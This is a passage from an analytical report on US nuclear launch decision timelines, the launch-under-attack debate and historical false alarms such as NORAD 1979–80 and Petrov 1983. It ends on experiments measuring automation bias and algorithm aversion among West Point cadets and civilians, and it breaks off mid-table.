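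The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives another estimate, from analysts, of less than 10 minutes, and lists an article by the arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis that puts the figure at four. The estimates probably differ partly because the longer one includes the time a president needs to absorb the information and review the options. Accounts of the launch time also vary. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, write that planners set aside at least five minutes for the launch sequence, while the Congressional Research Service quotes Blair as saying that Minuteman missiles would fire in two. Because the missiles leave over several minutes, a slightly late order would probably lose some of them rather than all.

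Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, describe a president and advisers going back and forth between working out what is happening and deciding what to do about it, with a nuclear response as one possible outcome. They object to drawing this process as a straight line towards a launch. The president can always take longer, and the timetable shows only when particular options expire. The Institute for Defense Analyses carried out the study to meet a congressional requirement, drawing on 33 interviews with current and former officials and other experts.

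A missile from a submarine near the American coast would arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. On Blair's timetable, officers need about ten minutes to reach and brief the president, and crews need about five more after the decision before the first missile leaves, which takes up the whole flight. Cruise missiles might arrive without warning, because they fly low and radars would probably miss them. In that case hesitation would make no difference, because there would be no warning to act on.

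A combined attack is harder to plan for. Submarine missiles could hit Washington by minute 15, while land-based missiles aimed at the silos were still in flight. The president might then die before the deadline for launching the missiles in those silos. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat to decision time.

Faster software would not change these limits much. Satellites already detect a launch within a minute, and Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They suggest the United States could concentrate on reducing false alarms instead. AI might save more time between minutes 1 and 10, by speeding up the assessment or preparing the options, but some of that saving could come from skipping checks, so a president might gain two minutes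 but receive a less trustworthy report. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to report an alarm and can no longer see the raw sensor data, because machine-learning tools process it.

### What a delay can destroy

| Minutes after launch | What a delay can cost |
|---|---|
| 4–10 | Time for the president to leave a likely target and for advisers to join the call |
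| 10–15 | Washington and its leaders, if nearby submarines take part in the attack |
| 17–22 | The chance to launch all the silo missiles, and then the chance to launch any |
| 27–30 | Missiles still in silos, bombers still at their bases and submarines still in port |
| 30 onwards | Links between surviving leaders and surviving weapons |

The table leaves out submarines at sea because a few minutes make no difference to them. Chambers and colleagues knew of no credible threat to American missile submarines on patrol, and Blair thinks they could last for days, weeks or months.

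*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* estimates that the United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads. Roughly 1,370 are on ballistic missiles, 300 are at bomber bases in the United States and 100 are bombs in Europe. About 400 of the missile warheads are in silos, one to a missile, which leaves about 970 on submarines.

As a rough calculation, suppose a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of the silo missiles, every bomber, and the half of the submarine warheads that are in port. A president who waited would have 485 warheads at sea and 40 in silos, or 525 in all. A president who launched every silo missile in time would have used 400 warheads and kept the 485 at sea, or 885 in all. Waiting would therefore leave 360 fewer warheads for retaliation. If half the silo missiles survived instead of a tenth, the difference would be 200.

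The silos' survival rate is the least certain number in that sum. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. How many survive depends on how accurate and reliable Russian warheads are, and on how many Russia aims at each silo.

Even in the worst case, it is unclear what the United States would use the 360 warheads for. The remaining 525 could destroy any country's major cities. Planners value silo missiles for hitting hardened military targets quickly, especially enemy silos, but Russia would have emptied many of its silos by attacking. Falcone and colleagues cite an analysis finding that the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian strike than before it. For example, if the attack destroyed a third of US warheads but removed half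 of the targets, the United States would have a third more warheads for each remaining target.

Hesitating in the final half hour would lose few additional bombers, because they are rarely on alert and most would be lost in a surprise attack whatever the president decided. In a crisis, commanders can disperse the bombers and send more submarines to sea, and Chambers and colleagues expect a Russian strike to be even less effective after these preparations. An alarm is more likely to be true in a crisis, but waiting puts less of the force at risk if it has already dispersed.

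The pressure to launch also depends on the size of the attack. Chambers and colleagues see little pressure if the incoming missiles threatened only a few silos, since hundreds of other land-based missiles would remain. They think the pressure would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely.

Some useful steps require no decision about using nuclear weapons. Besides moving the president, officials can tell the public to take shelter, and missile-defence crews can fire interceptors. People may die as a direct result if these steps are delayed. Interception would help mainly against a small attack, because Russian and Chinese missiles can get through current American defences. The planned Golden Dome shield is meant to change that. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard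 A. Correll, USN*, Correll, the 2025 nominee to lead Strategic Command, said one of its purposes was to guarantee the country's ability to retaliate. If it worked, more silos would survive and the country would lose less by waiting.

### Whether anyone could still give the order

Surviving submarines can retaliate only if someone with authority can reach them. Blair argues that this command link is the weakest part of the American force. A few dozen warheads aimed at command posts and communications might be enough to paralyse the force, and the command network would probably collapse within minutes or at most hours. Many of the aircraft meant to replace command posts on the ground are parked at airfields, where an attack could destroy them before they took off.

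According to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan dealt with the danger by giving senior officers authority to launch nuclear weapons if an enemy had struck and the leadership was dead or out of contact. That made hesitation less dangerous, because a president's death would not prevent a response. It also meant a general might start a launch the president had not intended. President Clinton withdrew the delegations in about 1993. If an attack killed the president now, the response would depend on a successor, which is the case Winnefeld worries about.

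Chambers and colleagues are more confident in the system. They note that the commander of Strategic Command told Congress it was ready and reliable, and that it includes a "thin line" of communications designed to work during a nuclear attack. But they accept that it is ageing and faces growing threats from cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons, and that a president who believed it was fragile might feel pressed to launch. Outsiders can't settle how reliable the system is because the test results are secret.

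Vulnerable silos and vulnerable communications create different deadlines. Crews must launch silo missiles before the warheads land to save them, but a president can use the submarines as long as the order goes out before communications fail. On Blair's timetable, the submarines start firing no earlier than minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have exploded. Fear of losing command is therefore a reason to decide early, but not necessarily to launch early. Winnefeld's proposal for a delayed response relies on this gap between decision and launch.

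### The dispute over launch under attack

The United States has formally had the option of launching under attack since 1979, according to Falcone and colleagues, though Blair practised such launches as a young officer some years earlier. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the country can still launch during an attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". Under the president's guidance, planners are to keep reducing any pressure to launch, but land-based missiles remain on daily alert. In *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, Mount and Kristensen (2024) point out that the guidance also left unchanged the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch.

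The Trump administration is revising some of this. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that there would be no formal nuclear posture review because the 2018 one was good enough (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*). By August he was describing a "relook at the employment guidance" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). The Arms Control Association (2026) expects the revisions to emphasise tactical weapons and limited strikes. Officials have not publicly withdrawn the 2024 wording on launch under attack.

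Chambers and colleagues defend the option mainly as a deterrent. An attacker who expects the silos to be empty by the time its warheads arrive cannot count on leaving the United States with only a small force. It must also fear that a president with only minutes to think would respond with hundreds of weapons. Blair, who calls launch on warning "a cosmic mistake waiting to happen", finds it appalling to treat the risk of a rushed decision as an advantage.

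The deterrence argument works only if some attacker would be deterred by American submarines and silo missiles together but not by the submarines alone. Chambers and colleagues' own assessment makes such an attacker hard to imagine. They say only Russia has enough weapons to attempt a disarming strike, and that it would almost certainly fail because it cannot find the submarines. They still want the extra margin because the existence of the United States would be at stake. Their case would be stronger if new sensors made submarines easier to track.

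The argument also concerns what an enemy expects before a war. Once missiles are in the air, the threat to launch promptly has failed to deter the attack, and carrying it out cannot change that. An unexpected hesitation at that point therefore would not weaken deterrence, although a reputation for hesitating might. Defenders of the option mostly consider what the country would lose in peacetime if enemies expected it to wait, while critics mostly consider what a president would lose by waiting during an attack, and both could be right about the losses they consider.

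A government could try to get both benefits by publicly keeping the option while privately planning to wait. But the procedures that make the threat believable may also push the president to carry it out. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, describing a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". People who play the president in exercises still complain of the same pressure. The Congressional Research Service reports the opposing view that prompt launch is not inherently dangerous, because a president can always choose to delay. Chambers and colleagues add that conference scripts have become more conversational and that training now focuses less on massive attacks. The pressure may have eased since Butler's time, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

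Critics of prompt launch disagree about why waiting would be acceptable. Falcone and colleagues rely heavily on the survival of the silos and on the shrinking number of targets. Blair relies on neither, and believes that waiting under present arrangements could leave the country unable to respond at all. Blair proposes building a command system that would survive an attack, because launching quickly would not preserve control of the war that followed. The claim that hesitation would do little harm is therefore much better supported for American weapons than for the people and communications that direct them.

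Waiting can also improve the response to a real attack. A retired general told Blair that he had stood beside President Carter during an exercise in which Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack. In a real war, that would have invited the Soviet Union to fire everything it had held back. The story is second-hand and concerns one exercise, but a president with more time could plausibly learn that the attack was small and choose a response that gave the enemy a reason to stop.

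Chambers and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, that a president fails to order a strike in time when it would have served important objectives. In their example, a nuclear war has already begun and there are signs that the enemy is preparing more strikes. The president is not confident enough in the intelligence to hit the enemy's missiles first, and the enemy strikes again. The evidence in such a case would be mostly intelligence about preparations, which is more ambiguous than a radar track, so an AI system's judgment could matter more than it would in the half hour after a launch.

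They also think a decision about prompt nuclear use would most likely arise in a regional war. An enemy might use a few nuclear weapons against an American ally, hoping to paralyze Washington. Delay would then harm the United States over hours or days, as the enemy strengthened its position or allies lost their nerve. Colby likewise rates a regional nuclear war as a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). In such a war, the president would know that an attack had happened and would mainly be unsure what to do next.

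### Countries with less to fall back on

Britain has almost no reason to launch under attack. All its own warheads are on submarines, so it has no missiles in silos that it would need to launch before they were destroyed. Prime ministers leave sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so the risk of losing command doesn't force anyone to decide within minutes.

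Russia has more to lose by waiting than the United States does. The Arms Control Association counts fewer than 800 strategic launchers for each country, but Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land. Some are on mobile launchers, which can survive if they leave their bases in time. Russia's published doctrine lists reliable information about an incoming ballistic missile attack as one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Chambers and colleagues believe the United States could not be confident of destroying Russia's force, but a cautious Russian planner may not want to rely on that.

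American targeting plans add to the pressure. Under a policy called damage limitation, the United States plans to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as possible before the enemy can fire them. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this encourages Russia and China to launch sooner in a crisis. The association campaigns for smaller arsenals, but its reasoning matches Ellsberg's point that one side's weapons can lower the other side's threshold for launching. Colby reportedly wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation. If Russian and Chinese leaders believed the change was real, it would be less risky for them to doubt an alarm for longer.

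China may be moving towards faster decisions. Outside analysts say that its new early-warning and rapid-response systems could support launch on warning for its silos. China has about 550 strategic launchers, and the Pentagon estimates that it has around 600 warheads and will have roughly 1,000 by 2030, according to bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of 600 warheads, 60 would be left, and American missile defences might stop some of those. Waiting would be safer if China had a larger arsenal or more submarines, and more dangerous if American software became better at finding mobile launchers or the Golden Dome missile defence system were effective.

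China's declared policy also makes launching on a false alarm especially damaging. *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Launching on a false warning would break that pledge, while launching on a correct one arguably would not, because the enemy would have fired first.

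India and Pakistan share a border, so a missile could arrive within minutes. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) argue that the two countries already have no margin for error. They give no flight times or force numbers, but they report that during the May 2025 conflict, AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread online faster than intelligence services could check it.

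Neither government would have enough time to hold a conference like the American one before the missiles landed. A leader who hesitated for three minutes might lose nothing, because the weapons could not have been launched in time anyway. Hesitation would do more damage earlier, if the government failed to disperse its launchers or protect its leaders when a crisis began. A government that doubts its weapons would survive even with these precautions has a reason to fire before any warning arrives.

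## How nuclear warning systems have handled the two errors

Strategic Command's Strategic Instruction 534-16 (SI 534-16), a 111-page manual dated September 2011, sets out how American warning crews should balance the risk of missing a missile against the risk of a false report. The command released a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) examines its rules in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (NUDET means nuclear detonation). The manual is good evidence of how the command thought about the two errors in 2011, but weaker evidence of what crews do now, because Hayes warns that a later instruction may have superseded it and that much of the equipment has probably changed.

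### Two standards for the same satellites

The manual covers two kinds of missile warning. Strategic warning tells the president and other national leaders about a missile attack, above all one on North America. Strategic Command requires it to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous" because leaders may base nuclear decisions on it. (The manual's glossary also uses "strategic warning" for intelligence that a war may be coming, which can arrive days ahead.)

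Theatre warning goes to commanders and troops in one region, such as the Gulf or Korea, who could be hit by shorter-range missiles. These missiles arrive so quickly that theatre commanders have adopted "assured" warning, in which crews report a possible launch as fast as they can, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". Despite its name, an assured warning is less certain than a strategic one. Troops can be fairly sure of being warned if a missile is coming, but any given warning may be false.

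Both kinds of warning rely on the same infrared satellites. One control station in Colorado processes the data and sends it out over two separate networks. The standards therefore differ mainly in how much evidence crews need before they send a report (the threshold c in signal detection theory), and much less in how well the sensors can tell a missile from a harmless event.

The formula for the action threshold, F/(F + M), supports having separate standards for warning soldiers and for strategic warning. A soldier who runs to a shelter for nothing loses a few minutes, while one who is warned too late may die, so F is small and M is large. F is larger for strategic warning because a false alarm could contribute to a nuclear war. But leaders also use strategic warning for steps that do little harm if the warning is false, such as moving the president, and a fast, doubtful report would be good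 enough for those. The American system deals with this partly through a series of escalating emergency conferences, which lets officers share a doubtful report without declaring an attack.

Hayes objects to how often the manual calls for "unambiguous" information. Real information is usually degraded, and Hayes considers it misleading, perhaps delusional, to design a system as if it were not. Strategic Command concedes much of this in the same manual. It divides a crew's work into detection (picking an event out of the background noise), discrimination (deciding whether the event threatens American interests) and notification (telling the command centres). It says crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports in each task, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

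### False reports and mission failures

For theatre crews, the manual defines a "false report" as a missile report that an operator released although the event did not meet the release criteria or did not happen. A "mission failure" is a missile event that met the criteria but that no operator released. The names suggest that the command wants crews to fear missing a missile more than sending a false report, which they cancel with a message and a conference call.

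Neither term covers a leader who receives a correct report and does not believe it. The crew has succeeded once it releases the report on time, whatever the recipient does next. The command also scores theatre warning on ten measures of effectiveness. The released copy omits these measures, but Hayes thinks they cover things like how long a message takes to reach everyone and how much time then remains before impact. A system could do well on all of those even if its users ignored it.

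Crews may not learn whether anyone believed their launch report. After sending it, they call on each recipient to acknowledge it, but according to the manual they should expect no reply from some users, particularly in real events. A commander who does not reply may be sceptical or busy.

To prevent accidental releases, theatre operators in peacetime must take two separate actions to send a report, such as pressing the release button twice. The same person does both, so this "two action release" rule protects against a slip of the hand but not against a mistaken judgment. In a crisis or war, the site commander may drop the second action. That probably saves only a second or two, and it removes the protection when a false report could do most harm. Strategic Command is accepting less protection against false reports in return for speed. Barrett and colleagues assumed that governments would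 do the same on a larger scale, by wanting evidence from only one kind of sensor in a crisis.

Site commanders have discretion only over theatre reports, so they cannot loosen the standard for a warning to the president. Hayes still worries that errors could spread between the two networks because they share satellites and ground stations.

If a fault keeps producing false reports, the crew of a theatre unit may also switch off the systems that send the unit's reports until someone fixes the fault. While those systems are off, nobody receives the unit's true reports either.

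### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

Dual phenomenology, the practice of checking satellites against radars, is the main protection against false strategic warnings. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators on a series of false alarms, shows why it is needed. The satellites must be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming crews with irrelevant data, a balance the senators called "a continuing problem".

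The satellites and radars often picked up something harmless. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine "missile display conferences", about seven a day, which dealt with natural phenomena and changes to the sensors. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the same period they convened four threat assessment conferences, the next level up, which bring in more senior officers. They have never convened a missile attack conference, the highest level, which would include the president.

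The check reduces false alarms but takes several minutes. Requiring both kinds of sensor to detect an attack also makes the system more likely to miss a real one, since either kind can fail to detect it.

A sensor might miss a launch because it does not cover the launch area. Strategic Command rates a satellite or radar system "green" when it covers at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat could come, so a green radar network could leave a quarter of that area uncovered. Radar would not confirm a launch from there, and an officer waiting for confirmation might wrongly conclude that the satellites had made a mistake.

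The attack itself could also explain a missing radar track. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine-launched missiles could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts before the land-based missiles arrived. The lack of a radar track is good evidence against an attack only if the radar is working, covers the right area and has had time to detect the missile rising above the horizon. Software that merged the two data streams would have to account for all three conditions before lowering its confidence that an attack was under way.

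### "Always" and "never"

Many measures that keep nuclear weapons always ready for use make it harder to ensure that they are never launched by accident or without authority. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, illustrate this always-never dilemma with the launch authority that presidents once delegated to senior officers. A commander who could launch without the president also had everything needed to make an unauthorised order look genuine. Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, unusually tight civilian control, which can make the other two harder to meet.

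In their strict sense, the "always" and "never" requirements cover neither of the errors that a warning can cause. If a president believes a false alarm and orders a launch, the order is valid, and the locks and codes that stop unauthorised launches would let it through. If the president instead disbelieves a true alarm, the weapons remain ready and under control, so neither requirement has failed. Protection against these errors has to come from the warning system and the people who interpret it.

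### Alarms that began inside the computers

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays and, automatically, on those of other command centres. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. But officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed within a minute that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had also detected none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles shown on the display.

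Ten fighters took off, along with the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The president was not on board. Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning of a massive attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The Arms Control Association says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that commanders ordered no extra alert measures for the nuclear forces. Brown wrote within days of the incident, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

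Investigators never fully explained the failure. NORAD's commander reported after four months of tests that they could not reproduce it, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

The best-known story about these alarms begins with a phone call to Brzezinski at three in the morning. The National Security Archive quotes the version told by Robert Gates, later a defense secretary, who heard it from Brzezinski. Odom called to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but decided to wait for confirmation before waking him. Odom called again to say there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

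Gates attributes the alarm to the exercise data of November 1979. The hour of the call doesn't fit that date well, because PBS reports that the November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning. The Arms Control Association dates the call to June 1980. Whichever date is right, Brzezinski believed the country was under attack and still waited. If the attack had been real, waiting would have used up time the president needed.

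The alarms of 1980 came from a faulty chip in a communications device at NORAD. The device constantly sent test messages that gave the number of attacking missiles as zero, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes the results. On 28 May one command centre saw 2,020 missiles and another saw 9,000, for about six seconds. On 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and then 200. Within two minutes the command had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Later the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly landed. A similar alarm on 6 June sent the crews to their aircraft again.

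The duty officers suspected a fault from the start. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: no satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Officers could make these comparisons because the raw sensor reports reached them by a separate route. If a program had merged everything into one picture before anyone saw it, the officers might not have had the first and third reasons.

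Strategic Air Command had sent out its crews without waiting to learn whether the data were sound. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, since the bombers would have had only a few minutes to escape. Even so, the command changed the rule. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a Pentagon talking paper, says that the command would no longer prepare its forces until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or data had come directly from the sensors. The new rule would prevent needless alerts like those of June, but in a real attack it would delay the bombers if NORAD was slow to judge and the direct data were late or missing.

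Brown saw this danger and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause "a real alarm to be ignored".

### Alarms that began with real objects

Other alarms came from real objects. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive says only that officers quickly realized the report was false.

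On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes the call to Brzezinski that morning. The duty officer at the Pentagon should technically have started a higher-level conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered doing so but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater attribute the warning to an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

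This is the closest case in the published American record to hesitation in the face of a confident warning. The officer had good reason to doubt the warning because the radar track was missing, but the shortage of time was a poor reason not to tell senior leaders, who needed whatever minutes were left. If the missile had been real, they would have lost those minutes because of the officer's decision, though one missile landing at sea would have given them little reason to retaliate at once. Odom thought that telling them would have achieved nothing, since they would have had only "uncertain data on which no confident decision could have been made".

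Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. The phrase means that the radar is working, but a user may take it to mean that an attack is probably under way. A few weeks earlier, another radar had correctly reported a track with high confidence, but the object turned out to be falling space debris.

On the night of 14 March 1980, the warning system correctly detected a missile launch, and officers had to decide whether it was an attack. The Soviet Union had launched the missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of its troops' training. One missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness, and the president's command aircraft started to roll. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought it had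 been prudent to hold the conference, even though the duty officers soon sorted out the odd readings.

Russian officers faced a similar problem in January 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket appeared on a radar near Murmansk. News of the planned launch had not reached the radar crew. The rocket looked like an American submarine-launched Trident missile, on a path suited to a high-altitude nuclear explosion meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear response. According to Commonplace Facts (2015), a popular history blog and so a weak source, the crew took eight of the ten available minutes to conclude that the rocket would not hit Russia. By that account, Yeltsin would have had two minutes left to respond if the missile had been real.

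### Petrov's reasons for doubt

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. It rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, hesitated in front of the screen, then rang army headquarters and reported a malfunction, according to his own account in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm.

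Petrov suspected a fault partly because the system showed only five missiles. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he had been briefed that an American attack would be massive. This was good Bayesian reasoning if the briefings were right, but it would also have led him to dismiss a real five-missile attack, and planners now take small nuclear strikes more seriously than a massive surprise attack.

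He also relied on colleagues and radar stations that had seen nothing. That evidence became stronger as the minutes passed. At first, missiles from the United States would have been below the radars' horizon, so the radar screens would have been empty even in an attack.

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, adds that Petrov knew the system was new and relatively untested. Under Bayes' rule, this is a reason to give less weight to its stated reliability. His most unusual reason for doubting the alert was that it seemed too clear. The report had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that it could have passed them all under those circumstances. This reasoning makes a user more suspicious as the machine's reported confidence rises, which is sensible only if faults tend to produce extreme readings. The American chip fault did so when it produced a false warning of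 thousands of missiles.

Petrov later put the odds at 50-50. That is far below any reasonable threshold for launching missiles but far above the threshold for alerting leaders or moving them to safety. On those odds, the best report would have been that an attack was possible but he doubted it. Petrov reported a malfunction instead, perhaps because he expected nobody above him to question a report of an attack. His conclusion was correct, but he may have under-reacted to the evidence he had.

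The popular version of the story also exaggerates how much depended on Petrov. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and several levels of command stood between him and a launch decision. Soviet planners in 1983 expected to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The BBC therefore probably overstated the risk when it said retaliation would have been almost certain. Petrov made a difficult and correct judgment, but war might have been avoided without it.

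### How long the doubts took to settle

The table includes a smaller alarm from June 1978, which Odom described to Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* (1978). A computer error at a radar in North Dakota caused it. Officers doubted the alarm from the beginning because that radar should have been one of the last to detect an attack, and the radars that should have detected one sooner had reported nothing.

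| Alarm | Time taken | How it ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1978 | 7 minutes | NORAD found the computer error | Odom |
| November 1979 | Under 6 minutes | Officers judged the attack false | Odom |
| March 1980 | 5 minutes | NORAD determined that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East | Odom |
| 3 June 1980 | 32 minutes | The Pentagon closed the conference | Department of Defense |
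| 6 June 1980 | 17 minutes | Strategic Air Command ended its alert | Department of Defense |
| September 1983 | 23 minutes | No missiles had landed | BBC |
| January 1995 | 8 minutes | The radar crew worked out the rocket's path | Commonplace Facts |

The times do not all measure the same thing. On 3 June 1980 the officers suspected a fault almost at once and spent most of the 32 minutes making sure and standing down. For the November 1979 alarm, the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes instead of six, probably because it counts up to NORAD's formal assessment. Still, all but two of these alarms took at least as long as the six or seven minutes an American president might have to decide, and those two took five or six minutes. People can doubt an alarm within seconds, but they often need most of the warning time to find out whether they were right.

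### A record made only of false alarms

All seven warnings in the table were false, so everyone who doubted one was right. We therefore can't estimate from this record how often people would doubt a true warning. An officer who could perfectly distinguish real attacks from false alarms would have dismissed all seven, but so would an officer who dismisses every alarm as a fault, and the record gives us no reason to think that real officers are more like the first than the second.

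The record is only slightly more informative about over-reaction. None of the seven alarms led to a launch, but if they were independent and equally dangerous, the chance that such an alarm leads to a launch could still be as high as about 35 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Even that limit may be too low, because if one of these alarms had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to compile a list.

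The list of alarms is also incomplete. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD kept no records of false data from its computers and communications before June 1980, although its spokesmen thought such data appeared two or three times a year. Officers in other countries may have dismissed alarms that their governments never disclosed. The list also cannot include a launch that the sensors missed.

The Soviet Union tested 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, and American crews could check whether their sensors had detected them. Such tests give engineers evidence of how well a satellite detects a real launch, but they can't show whether a duty officer would believe that a rocket was the start of a war.

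Most of the alarms also came when few people expected an attack. In quiet times an attack is so unlikely that officers should doubt almost any alarm, and their success in doing so is weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites William Perry, a former defense secretary, who asked what might have happened if the faults of 1980 had occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that if relations had been worse, or the Soviets had tested a missile at the same moment, officials might have been jumpier and launched the bombers or done something worse. Officers might also have made the opposite error and, after several false alarms in a month, dismissed a real attack as another chip failure. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that the "complacency" about false alerts disturbed him.

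A second American example from 1983 shows how a good outcome can make a doubtful decision look wise. During a NATO exercise called Able Archer, Soviet forces raised their alert to an unusual level, and Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots recommended that American forces not raise theirs. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes a presidential advisory board that later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". The reports of Soviet preparations were correct, and although Perroots's restraint may have calmed the situation, the board did not think he had understood the danger well.

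Drawing on these cases, Sankaran proposes training an algorithm on past false alarms so that, during a new alarm, it could generate arguments that no attack was happening. It might detect faults that frightened people overlook. But if past false alarms were its only examples, an algorithm that classified every warning as false would score 100 per cent. Developers would have to add simulated attacks, and the algorithm's ability to recognise a real attack would depend on how realistic the simulations were.

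Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who recognised the bad data of June 1980 could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. If Soviet submarines had fired ten minutes into the alarm of 3 June, the first true reports would have reached people who were already looking for a computer fault and had good reason to believe they had one. The satellites and coastal radars fed some displays directly, so the officers might have been able to tell the real reports from the false ones, but they would have had perhaps ten minutes to do it.

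## Experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice

No nuclear alarm on record has correctly warned of an attack, so past alarms cannot show how people would treat a correct warning. In experiments, researchers know the right answers, so they can give participants correct advice in some trials and wrong advice in others, then count how often they reject the correct advice or accept the wrong advice. A few experiments have simulated nuclear launch decisions. In the rest, participants identify aircraft, approve air strikes or decide whether to shoot a stranger, with far less at stake than a president would have.

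### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The experiment is unusually useful because it measures how often the same people reject correct AI advice and accept wrong advice.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five aircraft and were told after each whether they were right. Then they classified ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. After each answer, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, usually offered an opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. Some team members were said to have "undergone extensive testing and training", and others to be still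 in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in trials with AI advice from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves. They classified switching to wrong advice as automation bias and failing to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did (3.9 per cent of trials against 9.0 per cent), but rejected correct advice almost as often (44.4 per cent against 45.1 per cent).

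### What the percentages measure

On those figures, civilians rejected good advice five times as often as they followed bad advice, and cadets eleven times as often. But both percentages are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. To find how often people fell for wrong advice, we have to divide by the wrong-advice trials alone.

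The experiment had equal numbers of conditions with correct and incorrect advice, so each kind of advice should account for about half of the trials. The estimates in the table use that assumption.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
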